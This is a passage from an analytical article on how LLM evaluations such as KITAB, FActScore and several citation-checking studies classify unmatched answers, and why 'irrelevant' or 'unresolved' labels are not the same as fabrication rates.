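Abdin and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a language model writes a title from beginning to end. It can choose the first letter at once but has to plan several tokens ahead to end on a particular letter. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also did badly when it only had to choose among finished titles in the prompt.

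Part of the difficulty comes from checking many titles at once. In a separate test, Abdin and colleagues gave GPT-4 one title at a time, and half of the 400 titles met the constraint. GPT-4 was right 96 percent of the time about first letters and 80 percent of the time about last letters. The satisfied fractions cover only the titles that a model chose to list, so they are not directly comparable with these accuracies, but the drop from 80 percent to 0.31 for last letters is large.

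The two constraints also produced different kinds of errors when GPT-4 answered from memory. With a first-letter constraint, most of its wrong titles had no match among the author's books. With a last-letter constraint, it mostly listed books by the author whose titles ended in the wrong letter. A benchmark with more first-letter questions would therefore give a higher irrelevant fraction for the same model. KITAB's average of 0.26 for GPT-4 combines results ranging from 0.12 for questions about city names to 0.41 for first letters.

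### Nine models in 2024

Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran KITAB on nine leading models in *EUREKA*, a Microsoft Research evaluation. They liken the satisfied fraction to precision and completeness to recall, and define irrelevant titles as books that are not by the author or do not exist. The table shows their results in percent for questions with one constraint. All columns except the last are for answers from memory.

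| Model | Irrelevant | Satisfied | Unsatisfied | Completeness | All correct | Satisfied, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.5 | 50.5 | 29.0 | 18.7 | 2.7 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.6 | 53.7 | 25.7 | 20.3 | 3.6 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.4 | 55.3 | 22.2 | 20.6 | 3.6 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 24.5 | 47.0 | 28.4 | 23.3 | 2.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.5 | 54.9 | 20.5 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 89.1 |
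| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.7 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.2 | 44.2 | 24.5 | 16.0 | 2.6 | 85.9 |
| Mistral Large | 36.8 | 36.3 | 26.9 | 17.6 | 2.2 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.8 | 37.4 | 20.8 | 15.0 | 1.8 | 76.9 |

When answering from memory, no model had a satisfied fraction above 55.3 percent, and the irrelevant fraction ranged from 20.5 to 41.8 percent. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B had the same irrelevant fraction, but a larger share of the books Llama listed were correct, while GPT-4 found more of the correct books.

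The models improved more at selecting from a supplied list than at answering from memory. Llama 3.1 405B reached 89.1 percent satisfied with context, about 14 points above GPT-4, but led by only about 8 points when answering from memory. Self-context also no longer raised the irrelevant fraction for every model. For example, the fraction rose from 20.6 to 25.8 percent for GPT-4o but fell from 22.4 to 20.9 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 31.2 to 25.7 percent for Llama 3.1 70B.

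Adding a second constraint lowered the satisfied fraction and completeness for all nine models when they answered from memory, yet all nine gave a larger share of entirely correct answers. GPT-4o's share rose from 3.6 to 8.5 percent, while its satisfied fraction fell from 53.7 to 40.7 percent. This is probably because questions with two constraints have fewer correct titles, and a short list is easier to get entirely right even if the model makes more errors per title. According to Abdin and colleagues, one constraint rules out 67 percent of an author's books on average, and two rule out 87 percent. For an author with 20 books, that leaves between six and seven correct titles with one constraint and fewer than three with two.

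Both evaluations found that the irrelevant fraction depends on how well known the author is, measured by the number of sitelinks in Wikidata. Sitelinks connect an author's entry to pages on Wikipedia and related sites. In the 2023 results, the irrelevant fraction was high for authors with up to 10 sitelinks, then fell and levelled off. Balachandran and colleagues saw the same pattern in all the models they tested. The models also differed most for the least-known authors, so a test limited to famous writers would have missed most of the differences. GPT-4o and the Claude models had the lowest irrelevant fractions for the least-known authors.

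### Precision and recall for reasoning models in 2025

The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* gives KITAB scores for five models on the questions with one constraint. It calls them precision and recall, but they appear to be the satisfied fraction and completeness, because GPT-4o's scores are identical to those Balachandran and colleagues published. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model | Precision, no context | Recall, no context | Precision, with context | Recall, with context |
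|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 19.3 | 8.2 | 88.5 | 68.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 23.2 | 4.9 | 93.8 | 74.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 27.6 | 6.3 | 93.6 | 75.4 |
| o3-mini | 37.9 | 4.2 | 94.0 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 20.3 | 84.7 | 69.2 |

Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, and its two "reasoning" versions were trained further to work through problems step by step. When the models were given context, this training improved both precision and recall and moved both versions ahead of GPT-4o. When they answered from memory, precision rose but recall fell, as expected if the models gave shorter lists. If the averages can be treated as totals over all the questions, Phi-4-reasoning returned about half as many titles as Phi-4. A reader who looked only at precision would conclude that the model had become better at recalling books, although it found fewer of them.

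On average, about 81 percent of each answer Phi-4 gave from memory was wrong by KITAB's rules. The report does not give the irrelevant fraction, so we can't tell how much of that 81 percent was unmatched titles.

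## Why an irrelevant item may still be real

A title that KITAB labels irrelevant may be fabricated, misattributed, or correctly attributed but missing from the reference list. In the running example, four of the nine clusters (44 percent) are irrelevant, but only two (22 percent), both variants of the invented title T, are fabricated. Of the other two, R is misattributed and S is a correct answer missing from the reference list.

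### Examples from GPT-4's answers

Abdin and colleagues print two self-context answers that contain all three kinds. One, the list for Russell Humke Fitzgibbon, includes "Vatican in World Politics". Fitzgibbon wrote no such book, but Avro Manhattan, who often wrote about the Catholic Church and politics, published *The Vatican in World Politics* in 1949. If the title alone is enough to identify the book, the item is misattributed.

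The second answer concerns Johnston McCulley, the American magazine writer who created Zorro. GPT-4 had to list books of his that have a human name in the title. It began with "mark of zorro", "bold caballero", "crimson clown" and "crimson clown again". It then worked through the alphabet with titles beginning "crimson clowns", from "apprehension" through "success", "triumph" and "zeal" to "zestfulness", and ended up repeating strings such as "crimson clowns zestlessnesslessness".

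KITAB records 39 titles for McCulley, and none of them mentions a Crimson Clown, so the matching rules mark GPT-4's Crimson Clown titles as irrelevant. But the Crimson Clown is a real McCulley character. Street & Smith published *The Crimson Clown* in 1927 and *The Crimson Clown Again* in 1928. GPT-4 credited both to the right author, and KITAB's records lack them.

"Crimson clowns return" is harder to label. McCulley published two stories called "The Crimson Clown's Return", in 1930 and 1944, but both appeared in magazines and the question was about books. KITAB's own list is inconsistent about excluding magazine stories, since it includes *Avenging Twins Collect*, dated 2007, which first appeared as a magazine story in 1926. Whether a story counts as a book seems to depend on whether Open Library has a separate entry for it.

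Abdin and colleagues say that the first three titles in this answer are by McCulley and that the model then hallucinated variations on the Crimson Clown. They are plainly right about "zestfulness", but the fourth title is the real book from 1928. Even a person reading the titles one at a time can mistake a real book for an invention when the titles after it are nonsense.

### Why the benchmarks do not separate them

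Abdin and colleagues avoid calling irrelevant clusters hallucinations because a listed book may be real but written by someone else. They write that checking this would require access to "the whole set of books ever written". They add that some answers contain many titles that do not appear in a web search and may not exist.

The paper's wording is less careful elsewhere. The introduction calls irrelevant books "potentially hallucinated". The results section says that models "seem to fabricate significantly more irrelevant information" when asked for all of an author's books, and the conclusion says that models "fabricate irrelevant information" when they answer from memory. GPT-4 clearly did so in the McCulley answer, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens. Someone who read only the conclusion could easily mistake GPT-4's average irrelevant fraction of 0.26 for a fabrication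 rate.

In their description of the benchmark, Balachandran and colleagues class titles that do not exist as fabrication and real books by other people as factual mistakes. Their irrelevance score combines the two because "the two cases cannot be distinguished" without checking a title against all books ever published. In their summary of the results, they nevertheless describe irrelevance rates above 20 percent as "potentially information fabrication". Neither category covers books like *S* and *The Crimson Clown*, which are by the requested author but missing from the reference.

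### How reference lists lose real books

Some real books are missing from KITAB because it deliberately filters them out. One filter keeps only English titles, to fit prompts that ask for titles in English. If a novel has never been published in English, a model that lists it must translate the title to follow the prompt. The translated title will match neither KITAB's reference list nor the title of any published book, even though the novel exists.

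The limit of two authors per book removes anthologies, as intended, but it would also remove a textbook with three equal authors. If a model listed that textbook under any of the three, the item would count as irrelevant.

Other gaps come from the catalogue. Open Library may have no entry for a book, as apparently happened with the two Crimson Clown volumes. It may also list a book under a pen name, and McCulley used at least seven, so a search by the author's real name and birth year could miss it.

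All these gaps raise the irrelevant fraction, especially for authors who wrote in other languages, collaborated often or published mainly in magazines. Catalogues probably also have poorer records of little-known authors, for whom models had the highest irrelevant fractions. Missing records may therefore explain part of why those fractions were higher, although the next check suggests that missing records cannot explain most of the irrelevant titles overall.

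### KITAB's manual check

To estimate how often the reference was wrong, Abdin and colleagues searched the web for the unmatched titles from a sample of 200 questions for each model. At least one of these titles did belong to the author in 10 of the questions for GPT-4 (5 percent) and 12 of those for GPT-3.5 (6 percent).

These percentages limit how much the missing books can raise the average irrelevant fraction, because every question has the same weight in that average. Correcting the labels in one answer can lower its irrelevant fraction by at most 1, and only if every title was mislabeled. Correcting 10 of 200 answers can therefore lower the average by at most 10/200, or 5 percentage points. By the same calculation, the limit for GPT-3.5 is 6 points.

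The real effect is probably much smaller. In the running example, taking S out of the irrelevant group lowers the irrelevant fraction from 4/9 to 3/9, about 11 percentage points. If 5 percent of answers contained one error of that size, the average would fall by about 0.6 points. This is why Abdin and colleagues call their 5 percent an upper bound.

The main text of the paper says that "less than 5%" and "less than 6%" of questions may be affected, but the samples are too small to establish this. With 10 cases in a sample of 200, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of affected questions runs from about 2.7 to 9 percent. With 12 cases, it runs from about 3.5 to 10 percent. A cautious limit on the error would be nine or ten percentage points.

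The result also depends on the method of checking, since a web search can miss an obscure book and leave its title in the irrelevant group. Abdin and colleagues don't specify which prompt conditions the sampled answers came from. If some of the prompts supplied the author's books, those answers would have contained almost no irrelevant titles, and the share for answers from memory would be higher than 5 percent. A newer model that recalls more little-known books could also name real books missing from the reference more often than GPT-4 did in 2023.

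Even if we accept the check's result, we learn little from it about fabrication. If missing books account for at most 0.05 of GPT-4's irrelevant fraction of 0.26, at least 0.21 comes from titles that the author did not write. Those titles could all be invented or all be real books by other people. Searching library catalogues for each title would separate many of the real books from the invented ones, and a statistical correction could allow for some of the rest.

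### *Wonderlus*, a real film called a hallucination

KITAB's reference includes the author's books that fail the constraint, but ListQA's reference answers contain only the correct items, so a real item that doesn't answer the question has nothing to match. For the question about South Africa's Silwerskerm film award, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran therefore mark *Wonderlus* as hallucinated.

*Wonderlus* competed for the award in 2017 but lost to *Vaselinetjie*. Lea Vivier, who appears in *Wonderlus*, won the festival's prize for best actress. The model therefore named a real film from the right festival and year, and was wrong only about which film won. An invented title in its place would have received the same label and resulted in the same precision.

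Calling this a hallucination fits the broad use of the word but would mislead a reader who wanted to know how often models make up films. The label also depends on how the reference was built. If the reference had listed all the nominees along with the results, *Wonderlus* would have matched an entry but failed the constraint, like books P and Q in the running example. Under KITAB's scheme, it would then count as unsatisfied rather than irrelevant.

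ListQA's references can also lack correct items. Each comes from a single Wikipedia table, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge that a model loses credit for a valid item the table omits. They audited 481 questions and found errors in eight, or 1.7 percent, but they compared each answer with the table it came from, so the audit could not detect items missing from the table. They expect the dates and other conditions in the questions to reduce the problem, and publish the source page for each question so that others can correct the answers.

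### Labels in other evaluations

Methods that check statements against evidence, instead of a list of correct answers, also need a rule for what to do when they find nothing. VERIFY, an automatic method described in *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), searches the web and labels each statement supported, unsupported or undecidable. In *PolitNuggets* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents look for little-known political facts, a model grades biographical facts as true, likely true, uncertain or false.

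The table applies the written rules of five evaluations to the claim that the novelist in the running example wrote a given book.

| Evaluation | Labels | S (by the novelist, not in the reference) | R (by another writer) | T (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITAB | satisfied, unsatisfied, irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| ListQA | correct, incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
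| FActScore | supported, not supported, irrelevant | not supported, if Wikipedia lacks it too | not supported | not supported |
| VERIFY | supported, unsupported, undecidable | supported, if a search finds it | unsupported | undecidable, unless a search finds evidence against it |
| *PolitNuggets* | true, likely true, uncertain, false | true, if the evidence confirms it | false | likely true or uncertain |

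FActScore uses "irrelevant" for statements that are off the topic of the prompt or that depend on an earlier unsupported statement. SAFE, which also splits a response into individual facts, uses the word for material unrelated to the question. In KITAB, by contrast, a title can be irrelevant even though it is exactly the kind of thing the user asked for.

Irrelevant statements also lower a model's FActScore. For ChatGPT, Min and colleagues report 50.0 percent supported, 27.5 percent not supported and 8.3 percent irrelevant, with refusals to answer making up the rest. Its FActScore of 58.3 percent is 50.0 divided by the sum of these three figures. Leaving out the irrelevant statements would raise the score to about 65 percent. For the search-based PerplexityAI, which often copied irrelevant search results, the score would rise from 71.5 to about 85 percent.

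VERIFY's undecidable label is the closest to "unresolved". It covers statements that a web search cannot settle, plausible combinations of real facts that nobody can verify, and information that may be accurate but lacks context or is out of date. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give these statements half the weight of unsupported ones:

hallucination score = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(all verifiable statements)

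An invented title can therefore count for less than a real title credited to the wrong author. VERIFY calls a statement unsupported only if it finds confident evidence against it. A search for R will turn up the real author, so that error gets full weight. A search for T may find nothing, because nobody has written that T does not exist, and the invented title then gets half weight. Suppose VERIFY checked whether the novelist published each of the ten strings in the 1990s. P, Q and R would be unsupported and the two variants of T undecidable, for a score of (3 + 1)/√10, or about 1.26. If both variants were labelled unsupported, the score would be 1.58. The score can exceed 1, so it isn't the share of statements that are hallucinated.

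Undecidable statements also include matters of opinion. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B was no more precise than the smaller 70B version, and sometimes less so. They attribute this to more subjective content, which led to more undecidable labels. A model with a high undecidable count therefore may not be naming many things that can't be traced.

The grading instructions in *PolitNuggets* favour the model. If the evidence is "thin or ambiguous", the grader must choose "likely true", even though "uncertain" is available. An invented book with a plausible title and a few loosely related search results could therefore pass as probably real.

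Human checks suggest that failing to find support for a claim is weaker evidence than finding it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the authors labelled a sample of claims without seeing the automatic labels. They were to mark a claim as not supported only if the evidence contradicted part of it, and could answer "cannot tell from evidence". Among the claims on which they agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of the "supported" labels from VeriScore, an automatic method that uses web searches, but only 65 percent of the "unsupported" ones. With Wikipedia as the evidence instead, the figures were 76 and 78 percent.

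## Testing whether an unmatched item exists

In the running example, a search of large library catalogues would probably find books R and S, leaving only the two variants of the invented title T unmatched. Researchers have developed this kind of search furthest for citations. Most scholarly papers are listed in at least one public index, and many have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page for the paper.

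### The steps of a citation check

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, built an automatic check that works as follows:

1. A program splits the citation into title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and DOI. If it can't do this, it labels the citation unresolved.
2. If there is a DOI, the program looks it up in Crossref, a registry of DOIs.
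3. It searches Crossref and Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for the title and keeps up to five records from each.
4. It compares the citation with the records and gives each a score from 0 to 1.
5. It labels the citation existing if the score is at least 0.85, unresolved if it is from 0.60 up to 0.85, and fabricated if it is lower or the search found no record.

The score is a weighted sum:

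score = 0.60 × title similarity + 0.20 × author overlap + 0.15 × year agreement + 0.05 × venue similarity

Year agreement is 1 for the same year, 0.5 for a difference of one year and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model correctly cites a 2021 preprint, but the indexes have only the 2023 journal version. The title and authors match, but the year and venue add nothing to the score, so it is 0.80 and the citation is unresolved.

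An invented citation can also reach the middle band. The title measure, a token-set ratio, gives the maximum score if every word of one title appears in the other. A citation with a short invented title made of common technical words can therefore score 0.60 from the title alone.

The rule makes a closed-world assumption, treating any citation without a record in either index as nonexistent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that preprints, workshop papers and articles from regional journals may be missing from both.

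Looking up identifiers is not enough by itself. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compiled 2,526 references for testing citation checkers, and only 46 percent of the genuine ones have a DOI. A checker that looked up only DOIs caught 21.8 percent of the false references.

People usually make the final decision in careful audits. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no record of the work and some of its details are verifiably false. A reference that merely omits an author or a venue doesn't count. Part of the study covers references that name a venue in the field. For these, a missing record is stronger evidence of fabrication, because anyone can look through the papers a conference published in a given year.

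### Four models and five prompts

Zhao and colleagues put 144 questions from six groups of academic fields to Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B, without web search. The baseline prompt asked for a paragraph with five citations. One variation limited citations to works published in a given range of years, typically the five years up to 2025. Another asked for a survey of related work with eight citations. A non-disclosure prompt told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, and a final prompt combined all three constraints. The models produced 17,443 citations. The table shows the percentage of citations that were unresolved.

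| Model | Baseline | Date range | Survey | Non-disclosure | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 46.2 | 53.3 | 36.4 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 52.9 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 54.3 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 56.3 | 59.5 | 52.6 | 55.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 46.8 | 53.1 | 43.3 | 51.2 | 49.2 |

Unresolved was the most common label in 17 of the 20 combinations. The unresolved share varied much less than the other two and does not reflect large differences between models. With the baseline prompt, Claude Sonnet and Qwen had almost the same unresolved share, but 38.1 percent of Claude's citations existed and 15.7 percent were fabricated, compared with 9.0 and 44.2 percent of Qwen's.

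For most of the models, the date range worsened results more than either of the other two single constraints. The share of Claude's citations that existed fell from 38.1 to 11.9 percent, and the fabricated share more than doubled, to 34.7 percent, while the unresolved share rose by only 7 points. GPT-4o's existing share fell from 23.5 to 1.9 percent. Yet the models almost always gave years within the range. An invented citation can appear to meet the constraint because it includes a year, which an invented book title in KITAB does not.

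The unresolved share also depends on how much detail a model gives. With the non-disclosure prompt, models included fewer DOIs (11.4 percentage points fewer for LLaMA), and Zhao and colleagues think this moved some citations from the "existing" category to "unresolved". A model can therefore look less reliable because its citations are harder to check.

### What a precision of 0.43 means

Zhao and colleagues tested the program's labels by looking up 100 of the citations by hand in Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science bibliography. Precision here is the share of these labels that the human checkers also chose.

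| Program's label | Human: existing | Human: unresolved | Human: fabricated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Unresolved | 4 | 15 | 16 | 0.43 |
| Fabricated | 2 | 2 | 29 | 0.88 |

The precision of 0.43 for unresolved citations means that people couldn't settle 15 of the 35 either. It is not the share of citations that were real. People found that 16 of the other 20 were fabricated and 4 existed, so a reader who took "unresolved" to mean a real paper with a few typing errors would have been wrong about most of those 20.

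The program also missed many fabrications. The human checkers found 45 in the sample, and the program had labelled 16 of them unresolved. It had labelled two real works fabricated.

The audit is too small to estimate the fabrication rate precisely. With 16 fabrications among 35 unresolved citations, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 30 to 62 percent. The 35 citations also came from different models and prompts. An unresolved citation from Claude, which named more real papers, may be more likely to exist than one from Qwen. Zhao and colleagues apply the same proportions to every model in a sensitivity check, which could therefore misstate the differences between models.

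### Moving the threshold

A middle band of match scores can also consist almost entirely of real works. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models against Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works. Naser scored each match from 0 to 100, weighting the title at 60 percent, the authors at 20 percent and the year at 20 percent. A score of at least 80 is a "confirmed" match, and a score from 65 to 79 is a "probable" one. In the main results, Naser counted probable matches as hallucinated, which gives hallucination rates from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

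Naser then had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 citations from each group. The model classified as real all 75 confirmed matches, 71 of the 75 probable matches and 8 of the 75 citations with lower scores. Probable matches make up 58 percent of the citations that the main results count as hallucinated, so most of those citations probably refer to real papers.

The title measure helps explain this. It divides the number of distinct words two titles share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If a model gives the first five words of a ten-word title and leaves out the subtitle, the title similarity is 0.5. With the right authors and year, the citation scores 70 (30 for the title and 20 each for the authors and year) and counts as hallucinated. Zhao and colleagues' measure would give the same title full marks.

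Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the hallucination rate across all citations from 41.7 to 17.4 percent, with individual models ranging from 9.3 to 23.8 percent. It also changes how some models rank. GPT-5-nano has a lower rate than Llama 4 Maverick at a threshold of 80 (23.3 against 33.5 percent) but a higher one at 65 (17.8 against 11.8 percent).

However, the overall rate of 41.7 percent probably understates how often models hallucinate when answering from memory. Naser reports rates of 74.1 percent for prompts that asked for recent papers and 55.0 percent for those that asked for foundational ones, so other prompts must have lowered the average. These were likely the prompts that supplied a list of candidate papers, much like KITAB's with-context condition.

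### Searching more indexes

The number of indexes matters as well as the threshold. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models to supply it. Fifty of the removed references were themselves fabricated. The models worked without web search and gave 24,518 usable responses.

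A program searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It treated a similarity of at least 0.90 as a possible match, and the researchers reviewed every possible match by hand. They used four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | the title matches a real paper, and a DOI or PubMed number leads to that paper | 30.9% |
| Partial match | the title matches a real paper, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
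| Fabricated | the title matches no paper in the four indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | the model refused to give a reference | 1.7% |

Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 percent for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer 52.1 percent of the time, and 21.3 percent of the references it did give were fabricated. Among the models that rarely declined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 13.0 percent. The five models released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35.3 percent.

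In this study, "fabricated" means that the researchers could not verify the title in the four indexes. By their description, they manually reviewed titles that had a possible match, to exclude similar titles of different papers. This review could therefore correct false matches but not find real papers that the program had missed. If a model gives only the first 40 characters of an 80-character title, the similarity is 2 × 40/(40 + 80), or 67 percent. The reference then counts as fabricated unless an index stores the short title.

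Topaz and colleagues report that searching OpenAlex recovered 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature. A check limited to PubMed would probably have misclassified them as fabricated. If each of the 548 corresponds to one response, counting them as fabricated would have raised the overall rate from 55.4 to 57.6 percent. The average change is small, but it could be larger for a model that often cites work outside biomedicine.

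Narrower searches always err in this direction, because removing an index can only leave more real works unmatched. The problem is probably worse for Zhao and colleagues, who searched two indexes for citations from fields that included the humanities, where many important works are books. We also cannot tell from the 548 recovered works how many real ones are missing from all four indexes.

When Topaz and colleagues accepted only PubMed numbers as identifiers, the verifiable share fell from 30.9 to 18.0 percent, but the fabricated share didn't change, because that label depends on the title.

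### Real works with invented details

Many false citations combine details of a real work with invented details or details from another work. Among the verifiable references in the biomedical audit, the journal was right in 97.1 percent and the year in 95.8 percent, but the author list was right in 51.7 percent. Models typically gave the correct first author and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced similar shares of verifiable references (77.6 and 76.6 percent), but the author list was right in 78.7 percent of Opus 4.6's verifiable references and 28.7 percent of Sonnet 4.5's.

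Identifiers can be wrong in the same way. One model gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and heart disease but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. A program that checked only whether the number existed would have accepted the citation.

Whether a hybrid exists depends on which details identify the work, as with the newspaper's entry for *Hurricane Season*. Evaluators have settled this differently:

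- Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, a benchmark for citation checkers, count a reference as fake if any key detail is inconsistent with the real record.
- *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of conference papers, counts it only if no corresponding paper exists or at least two key details are wrong.
- Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, calculate a score with weights of 60 percent for the title, 25 for the authors and 15 for the venue. They call a citation verified from 80, partial from 60 and likely hallucinated below that.

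The table applies several sets of rules to a citation that gives a real paper's exact title, venue and year but invented authors and no identifier.

| Method | Score or rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80 | unresolved |
| Naser | 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 | confirmed |
| Topaz and colleagues | title found, no identifier | partial match |
| Neralla and colleagues | 60 + 0 + 15 = 75 | partial |
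| *HalluCitation Matters* | one wrong detail | not hallucinated |
| *CiteAudit* | authors inconsistent | fake |

The same citation can thus count as real, doubtful or fake. Kim and colleagues include several kinds of hybrid among their 14 types of false reference. They found that a different checker ranked first when they changed how they scored inaccurate citations of real works.

A matching title is especially weak evidence when a citation is a hybrid. Neralla and colleagues tested their checker on 100 confirmed false citations from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. It labelled 66 likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. The partial ones had an average title similarity of 93.6 out of 100 but an average author similarity of only 8.1, so a check of titles alone would have accepted most of them. The six labelled verified also had authors similar to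 those of a real paper, with an average similarity of 60.4.

If the program finds no authors or venue in a citation, it substitutes the title score for the missing part. The score of the citation in the table would rise from 75 to 100 if the citation left out both the invented authors and the venue. This avoids penalising incomplete references, but it lets a bare title pass without a check of who wrote the work.

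### How detectors do on real references

A test made only of false citations, such as the one Neralla and colleagues used, can't measure how often a detector rejects real works. Shi and colleagues therefore assembled two test sets that contain both real and false references. The generated set has 3,586 real references from official bibliographic records and 2,500 false ones made by changing a real reference's title, authors or other details. The real-world set has 2,889 correct and 467 false references collected from manuscripts and scholarly databases. The table gives the error rates in percent.

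| Detector | Real references flagged, generated set | Real references flagged, real-world set | False references missed, generated set | False references missed, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 47.7 | 8.6 | 21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8 | 26.2 | 1.0 | 25.3 |
| GPTZero | 17.4 | 47.0 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.2 | 14.3 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| *CiteAudit*'s own system | 3.8 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

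GPT-5.2 flagged no real references as fabricated in the generated set but 1,379 in the real-world set, where only about one in five of its flags was correct. References in manuscripts contain abbreviations, omissions and formatting errors that official records don't. Shi and colleagues also found that general-purpose models did not reliably search the web even when told to.

They nevertheless describe the results on the two sets as strongly consistent. Their statistical comparison covers only the share of false references caught by GPTZero, a commercial detector, which was 72.4 percent in both sets. It omits GPTZero's false-alarm rate, which rose from 17.4 to 47.0 percent. An evaluator who chose a detector based on the generated set could greatly overestimate how many real-world citations are fabricated.

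*CiteAudit*'s system searches the web and scholarly databases, then applies written matching rules. Titles must match word for word, apart from punctuation and similar details, but the publication date may differ by up to two years between a preprint and the published version. The rules also accept shortened author lists, although the benchmark defines a reference as false if it leaves out one of the paper's authors. Some of the system's errors may come from this conflict rather than from failed searches.

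Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, also found many false alarms when they ran five checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand, 71 of them real. Each checker wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the real references. RefChecker missed only one of the 33 problematic references but flagged 36 real ones, while HalluCiteChecker missed 15 and flagged 20. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors partly to incomplete indexes and partly to programs that misread references in PDF files, a problem unrelated to whether the work exists.

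Models can still flag many valid references as false when they are allowed to search databases. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.1 without any tools caught 83.7 percent of false references and wrongly flagged 41.1 percent of valid ones. With up to five searches per reference, it caught 96.7 percent but wrongly flagged 47.8 percent. Models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, without allowing for gaps in the index they had searched.

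### Items without a good index

A web address that doesn't work isn't necessarily fabricated, because real pages disappear. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) test whether an address works. If it doesn't, they look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They call the address stale if the archive has a copy and hallucinated if it doesn't.

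In a comparison of ten systems, 5.4 to 18.5 percent of the web addresses did not work, but only 3.0 to 13.3 percent counted as hallucinated. For OpenAI's deep research agent, about two-thirds of the dead addresses had once existed. The web archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never copied would count as hallucinated if the page later disappeared.

The checking tool built by Rao and colleagues has an "unknown" label, mostly for addresses whose sites block automated visits or return unclear errors. When they opened 600 of these addresses in an automated browser, 89 percent led to live pages or to sites that were only blocking access. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, most of the unresolved citations that people could settle were fabricated, so similar labels can cover very different items.

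Many other items have neither identifiers nor a dedicated index. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues faced this problem in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) with GPTKB, a database made entirely from a language model's answers. They asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about the people, places and things it had mentioned, and so on. This produced 101 million facts about 2.9 million entities, only 37 percent of which had an entry in Wikidata.

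To check a sample of entities, they retrieved five web search results for each name. Another language model used those results to label each entity verifiable, plausible or unverifiable. It labelled separate facts true, plausible, implausible or false in a similar way. Fictional characters were harder to verify than people, partly because the generating model continued series of names, producing entries such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72".

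*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4.1. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1 for GPTKB 2.0. The table shows the automatic labels as percentages.

| Version | Entities: verifiable / plausible / unverifiable | Facts: true / plausible / implausible / false |
|---|---|---|
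| GPTKB | 74 / 9 / 17 | 31 / 61 / 1 / 7 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | 85.3 / 3.4 / 11.3 | 75.5 / 5.0 / not reported / 19.5 |
| GPTKB 2.0 | 92.3 / 6.7 / 1.0 | 92.8 / 5.5 / 1.2 / 0.5 |

The entity labels distinguish a failed search from proof that something does not exist. In GPTKB 2.0, for example, "God and Fatherland", supposedly the English motto of the Colombian Air Force, is labelled unverifiable, and a John Martin who supposedly represented South Carolina in the Continental Congress is labelled plausible. A search for the name alone would find many people called John Martin, so the judges in this version also received a description of each entity.

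In a random sample of entities from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8 percent were missing from Wikidata, but web searches confirmed that 90.5 percent of the missing entities exist. An evaluator who treated absence from Wikidata as fabrication would have wrongly rejected about a third of the sample.

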